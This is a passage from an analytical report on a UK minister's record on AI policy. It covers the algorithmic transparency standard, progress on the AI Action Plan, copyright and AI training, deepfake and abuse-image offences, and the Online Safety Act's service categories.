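Plans for skills were further along. In his letter of 11 May, which Beyond the Vote also summarises, Mian set a target of raising digital, data and cyber specialists from 5% to 10% of the civil service by 2030. TechTrack, the scheme Clark mentioned in her first speech, would provide 2,000 apprenticeships by the same year.

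### Published records of algorithms

In the September 2024 debate, many MPs were worried that AI systems would discriminate. Clark replied that officials across government used tools such as the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a form in which a public body publishes what an algorithmic tool does and how it is used. According to the Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, the standard is compulsory for departments and for arm's-length bodies that deal directly with the public. There are some exemptions, including for national security.

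Clark's reply gave a generous picture of how much officials used it. The figures in the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) imply that only six records existed in May 2024. Two months after Clark's speech, Kyle was more candid. He told The Guardian that the public sector "hasn't taken seriously enough" the need for transparency about algorithms, as the law firm Burges Salmon recalls in *How is AI being used in UK government?*

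When PublicTechnology interviewed Clark in January 2025, there were 33 records, 18 of them from central government. Asked whether DSIT was having to push departments to comply, she replied, "I would not say there is a push." She described "huge excitement" among ministers, who she said had made her one of the most popular people in government. Two days later, DSIT officials told the Public Accounts Committee that there should be more records and talked about strengthening the "stick" of central controls. By June, officials who approved large digital projects involving AI were checking whether departments had complied with the standard. This was clearly a push, and probably a necessary one, because excitement about AI gives departments little reason to complete records about it.

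Clark also predicted that publication would speed up, and it did, with the total reaching 59 records by 8 May 2025. The next target was to publish a record by the end of 2025 for every relevant tool that departments had identified by March that year. The target left out arm's-length bodies, although the standard covers many of them. In November 2025 a DSIT minister, Ian Murray, told an MP that there were "over 36" records, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). That is well below the May total, so he was presumably using an old figure, and the department may not have been following the count closely.

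More records would only partly address the MPs' worry about bias. According to Murray, a record covers how a tool reaches decisions, what human oversight it has and what risks its owner has assessed. West Berkshire Council, for instance, has published a record of a program that automatically rejects some applications for a larger bin. A resident can learn from it that a program made the decision, and a researcher might notice a bad rule. But a record shows whether a tool treats one group worse than another only if somebody has tested for that, and it gives no one a way to overturn a decision. DSIT told the committee that a data bill then before Parliament, and now law, would let people challenge automated decisions.

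The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that this had not solved the problem. The committee heard that AI profiling of prisoners disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people. It found that people often do not know when AI is used in ways that affect them, and called the law "patchy and confused". Alison Gardner, a Labour MP whose point about safety Clark had answered in 2024, wrote a foreword to a report on the same subject by the Open Rights Group, a campaign organisation. She supports its call to regulate AI in the public sector, according to the group's *MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated*.

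### Results

In January 2026, four months after Clark left, the government published a progress report on the Action Plan. By its own count, the government had met its commitments on 38 of the 50 actions, though meeting a commitment could mean either starting something or finishing it.

The best figure was in health, where AI was by then helping to read a third of NHS chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans. The £21 million fund behind this was already paying for AI tools when Clifford wrote his plan, and he cited it as an example of how to spread a successful tool. The government can claim credit for continuing the scheme, but the result is weak evidence for the plan itself. The number of scans also does not measure how many cancers doctors found sooner.

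Councils had made a little progress with AI. Minute, a tool that writes up meetings, was supporting 1,000 officials in 22 local authorities, an average of about 45 in each. Extract, which turns old planning documents into usable data, was due to reach all councils by spring 2026. The government had also advertised for a tool to halve the time taken by the simplest planning applications, and planned regional trials by May.

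The progress report contradicts itself on AI tutoring in schools. Kendall, Kyle's successor, wrote in her foreword that the government had launched trials. According to the main text, the government had only announced them, and would invite bids from suppliers and begin work on the trials by March 2026. The often-quoted figure of 450,000 is the number of pupils on free school meals whom the tools "could support", and does not show that any pupil had used them.

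*What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026), a later review by the Government Digital Service, reports that AI had summarised over 150,000 meetings in the probation service and that this reduced paperwork for staff. The reduction is plausible, but the number of meetings measures use of the tool, not hours saved.

No independent body appears to have audited the Action Plan as a whole. Clark's first speech depended on productivity gains leading to savings, but NAO guidance reported in Digital Watch's *UK NAO guide sets AI oversight questions for public bodies* warns public bodies not to assume that gains from AI will become savings across an organisation. In August 2025, Clark gave the example of AI halving the time that social workers spend typing up notes. They could then see more families, which may be the best reason to buy the tool, but the council's wage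 bill would stay the same unless it employed fewer social workers or avoided hiring more.

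## Copyright, abusive images and online safety

Clark had no frontier AI bill to show MPs, but on copyright, sexual deepfakes and harmful websites she could point to existing law or a bill already on its way. The protection these gave people varied considerably and was probably weakest in copyright.

### Copyright

Companies copy text, images and music to train AI models, often using billions of items from the internet. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, anyone who copies a protected work in the UK generally needs the owner's permission. The exceptions closest to AI training cover temporary copies and data mining for non-commercial research, so they are probably little use to a company building a commercial model. But the law that applies depends on where the copying happens, and developers often train models in countries with looser rules, as the UK Government's *Report on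 Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. In the United States, many rely on "fair use", a defence that courts judge case by case.

On 17 December 2024 the government opened a consultation on copyright and AI with four options. It could leave the law alone, require licences in all cases, let developers mine any data, or let them mine it unless the rights holder opted out. It preferred the opt-out, with developers being more open about their training data. Ministers hoped to attract AI development to Britain while leaving creators some control and a chance of payment. The consultation closed on 25 February 2025, and many respondents used template letters.

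Clark first answered a written question on the subject on 3 December 2024, two weeks before the consultation opened. She told the Labour MP Graeme Downie that the UK had one of the best intellectual property systems in the world, according to UK Parliament, and that the government was "not aware of widespread concerns" about the impact of IP theft. Downie had asked how theft might affect AI innovation, which could as easily mean people stealing from AI companies as AI companies copying novels. If he meant the second, her answer looks complacent so close to the consultation. On 13 January 2025, according to Parallel Parliament, she said the Intellectual Property Office had identified three areas where AI could have a high impact: copyright, computer-generated works and "digital replicas", which are AI copies of a person's voice or face.

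After the consultation closed, Clark gave similar answers to MPs' questions about copyright. In April an MP asked how the government would uphold creators' rights, and whether it would require transparency and compensation for past use. Clark replied on 28 April that anyone who copied protected work in the UK infringed copyright unless they had a licence or an exception applied, according to Parallel Parliament. She said creators had ways to seek redress, gave no view on compensation and promised proposals "in due course". In her answer of 14 July, also on Parallel Parliament, she described the law in the same way but referred to an "existing" exception. The MP had asked how the government would stop AI companies' practices from widening the exceptions by default, so she may have added the word as a small reassurance.

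This was a correct statement of the law, and it was worth repeating while the government was considering a new exception. But the law covers only copying in the UK, so it does not help a British author whose book a company copied in California. Authors also struggle to get redress unless they know that a developer used their book, which developers often do not disclose.

On 2 May Clark answered a question about whether the department had estimated what proportion of large language models were trained on copyright material without licences. She gave no figure, saying only that the consultation had sought evidence on the subject (Parallel Parliament). A reliable estimate would have been difficult to make because developers kept their training data private. The government's decision to choose a preferred change to the law before it had such evidence is harder to defend. Over a year after the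 consultation closed, it still called its evidence on the effects of copyright "limited and uncertain". The impact assessment, the UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gave only an illustration of the likely costs and benefits.

None of these three answers mentions the opt-out. The government may already have been losing enthusiasm for it, or officials may have been avoiding comment while they read the responses. Sir Chris Bryant led for the government on copyright in debate, so Clark mostly did not have to defend the proposal.

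The creators' case was mostly practical. James Frith, the Labour MP for Bury North, made it in a debate on 23 April 2025, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Intellectual Property*. He argued that the law was clear and the problem was the "opacity" of the technology. No tool yet existed to make an opt-out meaningful. Website owners can already list the pages that automated crawlers should leave alone in a file called robots.txt, but Frith cited TollBit data showing that bots often scrape them anyway. Another MP said social media platforms remove the hidden data in image files that could record an artist's refusal. Unless developers disclosed their training data, artists who opted out also could not check whether the developers had complied.

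Frith also argued that an opt-out would break the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, because creators should not have to assert their rights in order to have them. This argument is less convincing, because international copyright treaties allow exceptions within limits and the EU already has a data-mining exception with an opt-out. He made a better point when he said that nobody in the EU had yet made the opt-out work. At the end of the debate, he said he had not heard a commitment to drop the proposed opt-out.

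The argument then moved to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which went back and forth between the two Houses as a result. Under the compromise, according to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright*, the government would publish a report and an economic assessment by 18 March 2026. In October 2025, after Clark had left, the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, told MPs that "if it does not work for creatives, it will not work for us", according to Westminster Brief's *Creative Copyright* (2025).

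In the March report the government said the opt-out was no longer its preferred option, but it proposed no replacement. Most respondents had rejected the opt-out, and even some in the AI and research sectors had complained that it would be stricter than the rules in other countries. The government accepted that greater transparency would help creators assert their rights, but proposed to develop "best practice" with industry instead of imposing a duty. It said it would not reform copyright until it was confident the reform would work.

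In December 2026 the law on AI training is still broadly as Clark described it. In *Protect creators' rights*, a petition with over 10,000 signatures, Phelan asked for a legal duty on developers to disclose the works they use. The government replied in August that it was still considering what role such a duty might have. The July reorganisation made it less clear who was responsible for AI and copyright, and Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to a minister in October to ask. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she also asked about a consultation on digital replicas that the government had planned for the summer.

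At the end of November, almost two years after Clark had named replicas as a high-impact area, performers were still waiting for action on them. Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026) reports that the two actors and others signed an open letter asking Nandy for "personality rights", which would let people object to unauthorised AI copies of themselves. The letter goes too far in claiming that no protections exist, since the March report says some laws already apply, though they do not cover every replica made without consent.

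The courts have not filled the gap either. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator, but dropped many of its most interesting claims at trial, according to DLA Piper (2026). The High Court gave judgment in November 2025 and did not find Stability AI liable for infringing Getty's copyright in the UK. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal a year later, but the appeal will not resolve every question about AI and copyright in the UK, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

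### Abusive images

The government moved faster on abusive images. On 26 February 2025 Clark told MPs that the Crime and Policing Bill would make it an offence to possess, create or supply AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse material. She also said that amendments to the Data (Use and Access) Bill would deal with people who create sexually explicit deepfakes without consent (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2025).

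The next day, Clark repeated in the Commons a longer explanation by Baroness Jones, given in response to Baroness Bertin's review of online pornography. According to the statement, sharing intimate images without consent, including deepfakes, was already an offence. The new offence would cover making such an image of an adult. It would also cover asking someone else to make one, wherever that person was and even if no image resulted. Otherwise, someone could order a deepfake from a website abroad, and the sharing offence would not apply until somebody passed it on.

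The offence on child abuse tools, by contrast, applies to the software before anyone has used it to make an image. This was a narrow departure from the government's usual preference for regulating AI at the point of use. A general image model that somebody misuses is probably not "designed" to generate abuse material, so the offence would do little to make the developers of such models build in safeguards.

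The Data (Use and Access) Act, which contains the adult deepfake offence, passed on 19 June 2025 (Wilkins, 2026, *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*), so this promised offence became law before Clark left office. The Crime and Policing Bill, which contains the offence on child abuse tools, was still before Parliament when she left.

Criminal offences deal with the people who make and share abusive images, but victims also need platforms to stop the images spreading. The Online Safety Act 2023, which the communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces, is meant to make them do so. In September 2026, more than 18 months after Clark's speech, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

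Clark had less to offer on labelling. In a January 2025 debate on children's social media accounts, the Liberal Democrat MP Cameron Thomas asked whether she would make websites identify doctored images. She replied, "I will come to that point", but did not return to it. The March 2026 report confirmed that nobody in the UK had a duty to label AI-generated content. In October Dinenage asked what had happened to a taskforce on labelling.

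### The Online Safety Act and its categories

The Online Safety Act requires search engines, and services on which users share content, to tackle illegal material and protect children from harmful material. Clark expected it to cover more than 100,000 services. A few of these, known as category 1, have further duties, such as giving adults more choice about what they see. On 4 February 2025 she asked a Commons committee to approve Ofcom's recommended thresholds for this category. A service would qualify if it had a system that recommends content to users and had more than 34 million UK users, or more than 7 million if it also let them forward or share content. The Conservative MP Sir Jeremy Wright said only about 12 to 16 services would qualify.

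Several MPs wanted small but dangerous sites, such as suicide forums, in category 1 as well. Parliament had amended the Act so that a threshold could depend on the number of users "or" on what a service allows them to do, and Labour had supported the change in opposition. Clark replied that the secretary of state "does not have the powers to include them", because the main test under the Act was how easily, quickly and widely content spreads. Kirsty Blackman, of the Scottish National Party, objected that the Act required the minister only to take this into account, not to be bound by it. Wright, a former attorney general, added that the word "or" would make no sense if a large number of users were always necessary. The exchange, in Hansard's *Draft Online Safety Act 2023* (2025), is one of the few occasions on which Clark sustained a legal argument under pressure, although she said she was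 following legal advice.

Blackman and Wright had the stronger argument, because Clark's own account showed that the government had the power to depart from Ofcom's advice. She said the secretary of state could do so if he explained why, and that the government had "decided" not to, partly for fear of unintended consequences. Her argument would have been stronger if she had claimed only that a tiny forum does not spread content widely, so a threshold that ignored this might have lost in court. She could also fairly say that small sites still had to deal with illegal content, and that Ofcom had set up a taskforce to pursue them. But small sites would escape the category 1 duties, which were the Act's main protections for adults against harmful but legal content. Clark offered to send Blackman a letter from government lawyers, then called her comments "absolutely outrageous". The committee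 approved the regulations.

The government made the rules on categories law on 26 February, according to UK Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2025). That day the Liberal Democrat MP Martin Wrigley asked Clark whether she would rework them to include small sites, and she again pointed to the illegal content duties and the taskforce. She also said that Ofcom had consulted for a long time on its codes of practice under the Act to protect them against legal challenge. A reasonable worry about the courts may also have shaped the decision on categories.

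The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, soon challenged the regulations. It argued that the thresholds were so broad that they would probably catch the encyclopaedia, as SCL's *High Court dismisses Wikimedia’s claim judicial review case* explains. One of its grounds concerned the paragraph that Clark had relied on. Johnson (2025) dismissed the claim on 11 August 2025 in *Wikimedia Foundation v Secretary of State for Science Innovation and Technology*. The ruling does not prove Clark right about small sites, because Wikimedia, unlike Blackman, was not arguing that the thresholds caught too little. The judge also gave ministers and Ofcom no "green light" to impede Wikipedia significantly without good reason, as Local Government Lawyer notes.

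Clark had told the committee that Ofcom expected to publish its register of categorised services that summer, and had urged MPs to approve the thresholds "without delay". According to the law firm Wiggin, Ofcom had not begun drawing up the register at the time of the judgment, partly because of the court case.
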